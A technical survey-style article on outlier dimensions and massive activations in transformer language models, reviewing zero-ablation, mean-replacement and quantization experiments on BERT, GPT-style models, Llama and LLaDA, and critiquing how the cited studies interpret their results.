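# The functional importance of outlier dimensions in transformers: evidence from ablation and quantization

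## Outlier dimensions and how their importance is tested

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Its layers update this vector in turn, and the model then uses the result to make a prediction. The vector has 768 entries in BERT-base, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, and several thousand in most larger models since.

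Most of these entries stay small, but in trained transformers a few coordinates of the vector carry values tens or even thousands of times larger than the typical entry, and they are the same coordinates from one text to the next. Setting them to zero can ruin a model that otherwise tolerates the loss of many of its weights. Their size also caused problems for early attempts at 8-bit quantization, which rounds numbers to a small set of levels so that they can be stored or multiplied with fewer bits. Researchers still disagree on whether these outliers are by-products of architecture and training that could be dropped or a functional part of the computation, partly because they have measured different things under similar names.

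### The hidden state and its normalization

Each layer computes an update from the current hidden state and adds it on. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for the computation inside that layer,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The hidden state is therefore a running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far, which is why many authors call it the residual stream. A coordinate, or dimension, is one fixed position in this vector. A large value that one layer adds to a coordinate remains there until a later layer adds a value of the opposite sign.

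A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. For each token, the attention block assigns a weight to every token that one can draw on (in GPT-style models, itself and the earlier ones), and the weights sum to one. It then adds the weighted average of information from those tokens to the token's hidden state. The feed-forward block processes each token separately.

Between these blocks sits a normalization step, which matters a good deal for everything that follows. LayerNorm, the older form, takes a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale $\gamma_j$ and a learned bias $\beta_j$ to each coordinate:

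$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2, \qquad y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which Meta's Llama models and many later open models use, leaves out the mean and the bias and divides by the length $\|x\|$ of the vector:

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x_j}{\|x\|}.$$

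In both formulas the divisor depends on all coordinates together, so one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 2,000 and the rest equal to 0.2. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly this ratio between the largest and the median value in LLaMA2-7B. RMSNorm (with all scales at 1) turns the large entry into about 64 and each of the others into about 0.006. If the large entry is set to zero, each of the others becomes about 1, roughly 156 times as large as before. Deleting such a coordinate therefore changes the whole input of the next block.

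Models differ in where they apply this step. BERT normalizes after each block, an arrangement called post-norm. It adds the block's output to the hidden state and passes the sum through LayerNorm, so the hidden state is itself a LayerNorm output, and the learned $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ directly set how large coordinate $j$ becomes. GPT-2 and Llama normalize before each block, which is called pre-norm. The block receives a normalized copy of the hidden state, while the hidden state itself is a running sum that passes from block to block without rescaling and can reach values in the thousands.

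### Definitions and thresholds

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for outliers in the weights alone. For the final LayerNorm of each BERT layer, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the scales and, separately, of the biases. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its scale and its bias both lay at least three standard deviations from their respective means in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, two dimensions qualify, numbers 308 and 381. They loosened the rule for models that did not fit it, requiring only a third of the layers for BERT-large and two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. They also checked that the weights have the expected effect on activations, the values that arise when the model processes text. Up to 95% of the tokens in a Wikipedia corpus had abnormally high magnitudes at the outlier dimensions.

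Work on quantization commonly defines outliers by the size of the activations. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) defines an outlier feature as a dimension that reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. Dettmers and colleagues chose 6 because their quantization method stopped losing accuracy once they treated all values of at least that size as outliers. They then set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier feature. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 outlier values per sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes the magnitude threshold as six standard deviations. The threshold applies to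 the inputs of the attention projections and of the first feed-forward layer. In a pre-norm model, most of those inputs have already been normalized, so a magnitude of 6 there does not correspond to a magnitude of 6 in the running sum.

Sun and colleagues define a massive activation as a single entry in a hidden state, at one coordinate of one token. Its magnitude must exceed 100 and be at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. A short sentence produces about 40,000 entries per layer, of which at most four are massive activations.

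Chen and colleagues applied this threshold to 24 recent open checkpoints, taking the median within a single token, and reported that 20 passed. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed despite a peak of 7,968 because the other entries of the same token are also large (median 13.9), which gives a ratio of only about 574. Three Qwen3.5 models failed because their values are modest throughout. The count of 20 is somewhat uncertain, because Gemma-2-2B is listed as passing even though its published peak of 2,992 and median of 50.5 give a ratio of about 59. The cut-off is a convention, and a model slightly below it may still contain values that cause problems.

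Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied another kind of outlier dimension, found in the last layer. They ranked all absolute values in that layer over 50,000 text fragments and called a dimension an outlier if its median value fell within the top 1%. They found between 4 and 36 such dimensions per model in eight language models. Most of these are not outliers in earlier layers, so although they are large for most tokens, they fail the requirement of persisting through the network.

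| Definition | What qualifies | Threshold | How widespread it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | a dimension, judged by its LayerNorm weights | scale and bias both 3 standard deviations from the mean | half of the layers |
| Dettmers and colleagues | a dimension, judged by its activations | magnitude 6 or more | 25% of layers, 6% of tokens |
| Sun and colleagues | a single entry at one token | above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | none |
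| Macocco and colleagues | a last-layer dimension, judged by its activations | median value in the layer's top 1% | half of the inputs, one layer |

These criteria pick out different dimensions in practice. Sun and colleagues applied the definition from *LLM.int8()* to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, counting only features that met it on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, none of which coincided with a dimension that carries massive activations. Outlier features can also occur in a model without massive activations. In one such model they examined, a Vision Transformer trained by masked autoencoding, dimension 927 is large for every image patch. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the distinction and notes that both phenomena widen the range that a quantizer must cover.

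The separation is not complete. Sun and colleagues note that earlier work found an outlier among the LayerNorm weights of LLaMA2-13B at dimension 2100, one of the two dimensions where that model has its massive activations. The finding of no overlap therefore concerns only one pair of definitions in two models of one family. It is still enough to rule out the common practice of treating an experiment on a handful of entries at the first token as evidence about dimensions that are large everywhere, or the reverse. Below, "outlier dimension" means a coordinate that is large for most tokens and in many layers, "massive activation" means a single large entry, and "outlier" alone covers both.

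### Zero ablation, mean replacement and random controls

The usual way to test whether a model depends on a value is to overwrite it and measure the change in performance. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, while mean replacement sets it to the same coordinate's average over many inputs.

Performance here mostly means perplexity. A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens. For BERT-base, Kovaleva and colleagues report a loss of 2.30 for the intact model, 2.31 with two random dimensions disabled, and 4.53 with the two outliers disabled. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 10.0, 10.1 and 93. Converting between the two measures helps when comparing studies, because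 adding a fixed amount to the loss multiplies the perplexity by a fixed factor. *LLM.int8()* reports that zeroing outlier features raises perplexity by 600–1000%, which corresponds to a loss increase of 1.9 to 2.4, close to the 2.2 in the BERT experiment.

What the two interventions remove is easiest to see if one splits the value of a coordinate into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input:

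$$h_j(x) = m_j + \delta_j(x).$$

Zero ablation deletes both terms, while mean replacement deletes only $\delta_j$, the part that varies with the text and could carry information about it. If zeroing does great damage and mean replacement does none, the model depends on a value of about that size but not on its fluctuations, so the coordinate works like a constant. Sun and colleagues found this pattern for massive activations in LLaMA2. If mean replacement also does damage, the variation matters too. If even zeroing does almost no damage, the value is dispensable at that point in that model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) observed this in several other models.

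Damage from zeroing a value is weaker evidence of that value's importance than it appears. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, separate two sources of harm: the model loses the information the value carried, and the replacement pushes the model into a state unlike any it met in training. They studied neurons inside attention heads, most of which vary around zero, and found that the choice between zero and the average as the replacement made a fairly small difference. For outliers the difference can be much larger. According to Sun and colleagues, the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, so zero is about 18 standard deviations from the mean. The corresponding figure is about 87 in LLaMA2-13B, and less than one for a coordinate of median size in the 7B model. Zeroing an ordinary coordinate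 therefore leaves it within its normal range, but zeroing a massive activation gives the later layers an input unlike those they met in training, and normalization then spreads the disturbance to all the other coordinates.

The random control tests whether the damage is specific to outlier dimensions. Researchers repeat the intervention on an equal number of ordinary coordinates, since a model might be sensitive to any edit of this kind. Kovaleva and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random draws, Macocco and colleagues averaged over ten, and Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of entries of near-median size. These controls match the number of edits but not their size, and setting a value of 2,000 to zero changes the hidden state far more than setting 0.2 to zero. If removing the outliers does much more damage than the control, those coordinates matter more than others, but the reason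 could be what they encode or simply how large they are. Replacing values with their mean helps distinguish these explanations, as does a comparison with weights chosen for magnitude alone, which Kovaleva and colleagues added.

Studies also differ in where they intervene. Sun and colleagues edited the hidden state once, at the layer where massive activations first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the rest of the computation run normally. Because the hidden state is a running sum, such an edit persists unless a later layer writes the value again. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the LayerNorm scale and bias of a dimension in every layer of BERT. For GPT-2, whose layers do not end in a LayerNorm, they disabled weights of the feed-forward output instead. Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer, after which few steps remain that could amplify or repair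 the damage. Because the interventions differ, equal percentages from these experiments do not imply that the dimensions are equally important.

### Two claims about necessity

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, describes the literature as split between those who regard massive activations as an artifact of the architecture and those who regard them as functional. Some of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish the claim that a particular trained model needs its outliers from the claim that any good model needs them. Ablation can support only the first claim, because it alters a trained network whose later layers developed with the large values present. A model may well collapse without them even though a different training run would have produced an equally good model that never had them.

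Testing the second claim, that outliers are necessary, requires training models differently, and the evidence so far leans against it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Ahmadian and colleagues that outlier dimensions depend on training conditions and are not an inherent product of model size. Park and colleagues later trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer, and it did not develop the usual outliers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that they could suppress massive activations without harming language modelling.

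Vemula draws the opposite conclusion from his own experiment. He gave small models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output. If the outlier were an artifact of the shared hidden state, it should have disappeared, but the models still formed a start-token outlier in the new channel. This shows that the tendency persists under one change of architecture, but not that performance depends on it. In the same experiment, normalizing the attention queries and keys of a standard model made its outlier much weaker (the largest dimension was 6.8 times the median, compared with 28.3 times without normalization) and left perplexity practically the same.

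## Zeroing dimensions that are large for most tokens

By 2021, pruning studies had shown that researchers could often delete up to half of a BERT model's parameters, as single weights or as whole attention heads and layers, and lose little accuracy. However, Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT did not tolerate the removal of 48 specific parameters out of about 110 million. Their experiment is still the natural starting point for claims that outlier dimensions matter.

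### Disabling two coordinates of BERT

Each of the 12 layers of BERT-base ends in a LayerNorm. Kovaleva and colleagues set its scale and bias to zero at coordinates 308 and 381 in every layer, which changes 48 parameters in total. The output at these coordinates is then exactly zero for every token. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that this is the same as zeroing the coordinates in the hidden state that leaves each layer. The coordinates can still be nonzero within a layer, because BERT has another LayerNorm after the attention block, whose weights they left unchanged. Those weights are also unusual at 308 and 381, so the feed-forward block can still receive a sizeable value there.

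The experimenters tested BERT on the task it was trained on. They hid 15% of the tokens in WikiText passages of up to 256 tokens and measured the model's loss on the hidden ones. The loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53. They repeated the test on five related models, disabling all the outlier dimensions that their weight-based rule had found in each, and compared the results with a random control. The perplexities below are calculated from the losses.

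| Model | Outlier dimensions | Loss, intact | Loss, random dimensions disabled | Loss, most damaging outlier disabled | Loss, all outliers disabled | Perplexity, intact and all disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 10 and 19 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.87 | 3.21 | 7 and 25 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 10 and 93 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 | 10 and 242 |
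| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 3.21 | 6.92 | 7 and 1,012 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 7 and 2,566 |

RoBERTa suffers most. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would give a loss of about 10.8, and the damaged model is still somewhat better than that. In practice its output is useless. Given a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with six words hidden, the intact model recovered four of them and found plausible substitutes for the other two. With two random dimensions disabled it did almost the same. With the two outliers disabled it filled the gaps with nonsense, and it also garbled words that had been visible all along: "blend" came out as "acker". The hidden states of the visible tokens had moved so far that the output layer matched them to different words. (The paper's text attributes a nearly fourfold rise in RoBERTa's loss to the removal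 of 24 numbers. According to its own table, 24 numbers give a factor of 2.6, and it takes all 48 to reach a factor of nearly four.)

In BERT-base, disabling dimension 308 alone adds 1.02 to the loss and disabling 381 alone adds 0.14, but disabling both adds 2.23, nearly twice the sum of the separate effects. Each dimension may partly compensate for the other when only one is disabled, or the two disturbances may amplify each other in later layers, and the losses are consistent with both explanations.

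The positions of the outliers, such as 308 and 381, vary between trained versions of the same model. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published copies of BERT-base, one from Google and one from the model library Hugging Face, have their outliers at different coordinates and with different signs. Puccetti and colleagues found them at 218 and 674 in another BERT-base, which other researchers had trained from a different random start. A few coordinates become outliers in each training run, but an analyst has to locate them anew in each model.

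### Effects on language-understanding tasks

A model with a higher loss on hidden words may still do well at the tasks people use it for, so Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base (continued its training on labelled examples) for each task in GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests, and then disabled the outliers in the fine-tuned models. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. The four middle columns of the table show results from the original study, and the last column shows results from the replication. All changes are in points on a 100-point scale.

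| Task | Intact | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both | Without both, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (rate how similar two sentences are) | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −53.3 |
| CoLA (judge whether a sentence is grammatical) | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −41.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −26.1 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −16.8 |
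| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | −16.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | −16.9 |
| RTE (a smaller test similar to MNLI) | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −11.0 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −29.2 |

Disabling random pairs of ordinary dimensions changed scores by at most 1.1 points in the original study and half a point in the replication. The drops from disabling outlier dimensions are hard to compare between tasks because random guessing would score differently on each. After a 10-point drop, the RTE score is about 52%, close to chance for a task with two possible answers. The damaged model's 56% on MNLI is still much better than chance because that task has three possible answers.

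Zeroing coordinate 308 lowers the model's score by 23.4 points on sentence similarity (STS-B) and by only about two on grammaticality (CoLA), while zeroing 381 lowers the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points. The replication confirms the order of these effects but not their exact sizes. In the replication, zeroing 308 lowers the CoLA score by 9.6 points, and the STS-B score without 308 has a standard deviation of 17.4 points across runs. The pattern suggests that zeroing an outlier does more than break the network in some general way, because one would then expect the same coordinate to do the most damage on every task. However, each task has its own fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning may have changed how strongly the later layers depend on each coordinate.

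Kovaleva and colleagues write that disabling both outliers does more damage than disabling one "across the board". MRPC is an exception in their table, where disabling both lowers the score by 8.6 points and disabling 308 alone lowers it by 10.5. In the replication, the damaged models' scores on this task have standard deviations of 12 to 16 points, so the exception, like any other single MRPC figure, probably means little.

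### Large weights or recurring positions

Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether these coordinates matter because their weights are large or because the unusual weights sit at the same position in layer after layer. They zeroed the same number of scale-and-bias pairs in BERT-base, 12 to match the removal of one outlier dimension and 24 to match the removal of two, but chose the pairs by other rules. One rule took the pairs with the largest scales anywhere in the model, and another took those with the largest biases.

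| Pairs set to zero | Loss, 12 pairs | Loss, 24 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Random | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Largest scales | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Outlier 381 | 2.44 | |
| Outlier 308 | 3.32 | |
| Outliers 308 and 381 | | 4.53 |

With 12 pairs, position makes no clear difference. Zeroing the largest biases hurts almost as much as removing outlier 308, and removing outlier 381 hurts less than zeroing by either size-based rule. Removing the outliers is clearly worse only with 24 pairs, where it adds 2.23 to the loss, compared with 1.12 for zeroing the largest biases. Kovaleva and colleagues describe this gap as a factor of 1.3, which is the ratio of the total losses, but removing the outliers increases the loss by about twice as much.

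Even in this comparison, the pairs selected by size very probably include many of the outlier's own weights. According to the paper's appendix, the bias with the largest absolute value belongs to coordinate 308 or 381 in eight of the twelve layers, and coordinate 308 also has the largest scale in layers 8 to 11. Neither rule excludes these coordinates. The loss of 3.21 may therefore come largely from outlier weights, in which case it does not show that large biases elsewhere matter as much. To separate size from position, one would have to exclude 308 and 381 and then zero the largest remaining biases.

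The same appendix shows that an "unusual" scale can be very small. In every layer, the scale of coordinate 381 is among the ten smallest of 768. In layer 11 its scale is 0.185 and its bias is 1.234, the largest in that layer. The output there is $0.185\,z_j + 1.234$, which hardly varies unless the normalized input $z_j$ is large. In the later layers, by contrast, the scale of coordinate 308 rises to as much as 1.67, which amplifies any variation in its input. The ablation sets both scale and bias to zero, which removes the variable and constant parts of the output together, so the loss figures don't show which part the model was using.

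Kovaleva and colleagues also varied the set of layers in which they disabled the two outliers:

| Layers | 1 | 12 | 11–12 | 9–12 | 7–12 | 1–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.33 | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 4.53 |

Zeroing these dimensions in the first layer alone or the last layer alone has little effect. The next LayerNorm probably repairs the edit to the first layer, because its bias is a learned constant that does not depend on the input and so puts a typical value back into the coordinate. Nothing repairs the edit to the last layer, but there are no later layers for it to disrupt. The loss rises steeply only when the edit also covers the first six layers, which leaves later layers no intact LayerNorm output to restore the coordinate. This is the better evidence that recurrence matters. It would be stronger if the series also included an edit to the first six layers alone,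 because the number of edits currently increases with the depth they cover.

Puccetti and colleagues also found that removing coordinate 381 does the most harm in layers 4 to 6, while removing 308 harms the prediction of hidden words more towards the end of the network. They relate this difference to how the coordinates track word frequency.

Recurrence also explains why earlier pruning studies did not reveal the effect. In a blog post on their paper, Kovaleva and colleagues note that ordinary pruning selects weights by size or importance and has no rule for removing the same coordinate from every layer. A pruned model may lose half its weights and still keep enough of the outlier in enough layers to work. They recommend that compression methods explicitly avoid pruning the same position throughout a model. They also warn that anyone who can edit a model's weights could ruin it by changing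 a few of them, and suggest comparing file checksums as a simple safeguard.

### Results from other architectures

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested four models outside the BERT family. This time they selected dimensions by their effect instead of by unusual weights. They disabled each dimension in turn, then disabled the most damaging ones together. In ELECTRA, a text encoder with a different training task, disabling two dimensions raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1. In XLNet, which learns to predict tokens in varying orders, disabling two dimensions raised it from 5.2 to 8.4. In BART, tested on summarizing news articles, the loss rose from 3.1 to 4.4. These results show that a few dimensions matter far more than the rest. They are weaker evidence that dimensions with large values matter, because the dimensions were chosen by their effect.

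The definition that Puccetti and colleagues adopt is circular in a similar way. They observed that some dimensions with unusual weights can be removed without much harm, so they reserved the word "outlier" for those whose removal damages accuracy on a chosen task at least five times as much as removing others. Under this definition, removing outliers hurts accuracy by construction. The informative finding is their initial observation that some dimensions meet the magnitude criterion but are not important.

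GPT-2 gave the weakest result of the four. Disabling one dimension in the version with about 770 million parameters raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, an increase of about 22% in perplexity. Disabling six at once multiplied perplexity by more than 300. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that a larger model is more robust to the loss of individual weights, but the test also differed from the others in ways that could explain the smaller effect. It disabled one dimension, while the encoder tests disabled two, and it acted on the feed-forward output weights instead of a LayerNorm. Zeroing these weights at a coordinate stops the feed-forward blocks from contributing to it, but the attention blocks and the initial token vector still do, so the coordinate becomes smaller or different but not zero.

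Outside language, the effect of removing outlier dimensions varies. Puccetti and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, on two image-classification sets. With 100 classes, removing its two candidate dimensions (187 and 759) lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9%, although removing either one alone lowered it by at most two percentage points. With 10 classes, removing both lowered accuracy only from 98.6% to 98.5%. They suggest that the ten classes are far enough apart in the model's hidden space to stay separate even when the representation is distorted. If so, the measured importance of an outlier dimension depends on how precise the task requires the representation to be, and an easy benchmark may not reveal the damage. They found no outlier dimensions in two other transformers, one for protein sequences and one for speech.

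*DINOv3* (2025) reports a counterexample in much larger vision models, which have 7 billion parameters and learn from images without labels. These models have a small set of very large dimensions that resemble the outliers in BERT because they persist across layers and grow with depth. Removing them from the trained model made no significant difference to performance. The final normalization had learned to scale these dimensions down strongly, which would explain why the output hardly depends on them. It remains unclear what they contribute to the intermediate layers.

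### Attention and perplexity in larger language models

Dettmers and colleagues extended the ablation to models as large as those at which 8-bit quantization began to fail. They examined ten GPT-style models from three training codebases, with 117 million to 13 billion parameters. Selecting dimensions by the size of their activations, they found between one and seven outlier dimensions in each model. They set these to zero in the hidden states just before the attention projections, the matrices that turn each hidden state into the vectors used by attention, and measured two effects.

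The first measure was how sharply attention focuses. An attention block computes a query vector for the token it is updating and a key vector for each token it can draw on. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The largest of these weights is the top-1 probability. Removing the outlier features lowered its average over the models from about 40% to about 20%, which means attention became much more diffuse. The second measure was perplexity, which rose by 600–1000%. Removing seven random dimensions instead lowered the top-1 probability by at most 0.3 percentage points and raised perplexity by about 0.1%.

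The two measurements treat the rest of the network differently. To measure the effect on attention, Dettmers and colleagues tested each layer separately. They recorded the altered attention weights but passed the original ones forward, so every layer received a normal input apart from the zeroed coordinates. If they had passed the altered output forward, attention in the second layer could have changed both because its own input lacked the outlier coordinates and because the first layer's output was abnormal. Some thirty layers later, the inherited error could have been much larger than the effect of zeroing that layer's own coordinates.

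Perplexity cannot be measured in this way because it depends on the model's final predictions, which an edit in an early layer can affect only through all the later layers. For perplexity, the experimenters therefore let the altered hidden states propagate. The resulting figure measures the damage to the whole network, including errors that built up along the way, but does not show how much each layer contributed. The attention figure isolates the direct effect on each layer but leaves open whether a more diffuse attention pattern would have made the predictions worse.

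One might wonder how a coordinate that is large at nearly every token can affect attention at all. For a token $t$ that draws on a token $i$, the score is

$$s_{ti} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $x_t$ and $x_i$ are the normalized hidden states, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose coordinate $j$ has exactly the same value $c$ at every token. Through the keys, it adds the same amount to the score of every token $i$, and softmax ignores an amount that all scores share. Through the query, it adds

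$$\frac{c\,(w^Q_j \cdot W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

with $w^Q_j$ for column $j$ of $W_Q$. This term does differ between the tokens $i$, but it is the same whichever token $t$ is asking. A constant coordinate can thus give the model a fixed preference for certain tokens. (In models such as GPT-J, which encode position by rotating queries and keys, the cancellation is not exact and the preference also depends on distance.) The fall in top-1 probability could come from the loss of such a preference or from the loss of real differences between tokens, and since the edit removed the coordinates from queries and keys alike, the experiment does not separate the two.

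The results for individual models show that the size of an outlier is a poor guide to the size of its effect on attention.

| Model | Outlier features | Typical values of the commonest outlier | Share of layers and of token positions | Top-1 probability, with and without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M | 1 | −8 to −6 | 25% and 6% | 45% and 19% |
| Meta, 125M | 2 | −40 to −11 | 25% and 22% | 32% and 24% |
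| Meta, 2.7B | 5 | −25 to −9 | 52% and 18% | 45% and 13% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 6 | −21 to −14 | 62% and 28% | 55% and 10% |
| Meta, 6.7B | 6 | −44 to −35 | 100% and 75% | 35% and 13% |
| Meta, 13B | 7 | −63 to −45 | 100% and 73% | 37% and 16% |

The smallest GPT-2 has a single outlier feature, which only just meets the criteria for layers and token positions. Removing it cuts the top-1 probability by 26 points, more than removing seven far larger features does in the 13-billion-parameter model. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish a trend. But it is evidence against the idea that outliers matter for attention only once they have spread to every layer, at around 6.7 billion parameters. The changes at that size are mainly in how large the outliers are and how widely they occur, the properties that make quantization difficult.

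Dettmers and colleagues also conclude that even tiny errors in these dimensions greatly harm the model. The ablation alone does not support this. Setting a value of 40 to zero is an error of 100%, while 8-bit rounding with a step fitted to that value changes it by less than half a percent. A model may collapse under the first error and be almost unaffected by the second. Testing whether outlier dimensions need high precision requires varying the precision, as the quantization experiments do. The random control also zeroes much smaller values. In these models, outliers are 3 to 20 times as large as the largest values in other dimensions, which mostly stay between −3.5 and 3.5.

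### The outlier channel of LLaDA-8B

The most extreme dependence on a single coordinate occurs in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. It starts from a sequence of masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, whereas GPT-style (autoregressive) models write one token at a time from left to right. Its architecture is otherwise nearly identical to that of Llama-3.1-8B, so the two are easy to compare. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found that one coordinate of LLaDA, channel 3848, stays large at all token positions through roughly the first half of the layers. It is up to five times as large as the next largest channel, and its size hardly changes as the model fills in the text.

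They removed this channel and tested the model on a small subset of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Accuracy fell from 83% to 0%. When asked what 16 glasses cost if every second one is discounted, the model repeated "buy" over and over. Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B, number 291, lowered accuracy by only 4 points, to 79%.

Conzelmann and colleagues conclude that this fragility has no parallel in autoregressive models of comparable size. The comparison is uneven, because Llama's largest channel changes at almost every layer. Removing channel 291 from Llama removes a value that dominates in only part of the network, while removing channel 3848 from LLaDA removes the dominant value from all the early layers. A closer match would remove several of Llama's large channels together, much as Dettmers and colleagues removed six or seven from models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters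 and saw perplexity rise at least sevenfold. LLaDA seems to differ from Llama in its concentration in one coordinate, but not in its dependence on very few coordinates.

The paper also describes outliers in autoregressive models as limited to specific tokens. This is true of massive activations, but the outlier features in the larger models above appear at about three quarters of all positions. LLaDA's channel is an outlier dimension in the same sense as those features, only more extreme. Conzelmann and colleagues suspect that it works like a learned constant bias, but they did not test this directly by fixing the channel at its average.

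LLaDA depends heavily on one coordinate, but quantizing its weights hurt it far less than it hurt Llama. Conzelmann and colleagues applied GPTQ, which rounds a model's weights and uses sample texts to keep each layer's output close to the original. At 3 bits per weight, LLaDA's score on GSM8K fell by 1.8% and Llama's by 64.7%. This does not contradict the ablation, because GPTQ rounds only the weights and leaves the activations at their usual precision, including the large value in channel 3848. The experiment therefore does not test how outliers affect activation quantization, where a single large value forces coarser rounding of all the values quantized with it.

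Pruning gave a similar result. At 50% sparsity (half of the weights set to zero), LLaDA kept almost twice as much accuracy on GSM8K as Llama. The pruning method, WANDA, accounts for the size of the activations that each weight multiplies, so it spares the weights applied to the outlier channel. LLaDA also did 8.4% better when its early layers lost more weights than its later ones, while Llama did 8.4% worse with the same allocation. The layers with the dominant outlier therefore tolerated pruning best. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the rest of those layers. The hidden states of early layers are almost parallel to one another, partly because one huge coordinate dominates them, but they are still aligned, though less closely, when that coordinate is excluded.

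The outlier is probably not what makes LLaDA robust to compression. To isolate the effect of the training objective, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two models of 160 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, one as a diffusion model and one as an autoregressive model. The diffusion model again lost less from compression, yet it had no dominant channel, so robustness evidently doesn't require one. The pair also provides no evidence that diffusion training produces a dominant channel, though the researchers expected none at this scale. The only other large diffusion model they examined, DREAM-7B, began as an autoregressive model and kept that model's pattern, so the evidence for a dominant channel so far comes only from LLaDA.

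### Unfamiliar states and recovery through training

As with any zero ablation, part of the damage in these experiments may come from the network's response to an unfamiliar input. The size of that part depends on what one removes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares replacement with zeros and replacement with averages for whole attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting the outputs of the five heads most important for GSM8K to zero lowered performance on that test by 40.6%, and setting them to their averages lowered it by 36.3%. This difference is within the variation between samples, so zeroing was not misleading for these heads.

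That reassurance doesn't apply to outlier dimensions, because their typical values can be much further from zero than those of ordinary dimensions. None of the ablations in BERT, the GPT-style models or LLaDA were compared with replacing the values by their mean, so they cannot show whether the models needed the information in these dimensions or only a value of the usual size. Researchers have made that comparison for massive activations, and the results change the interpretation considerably.

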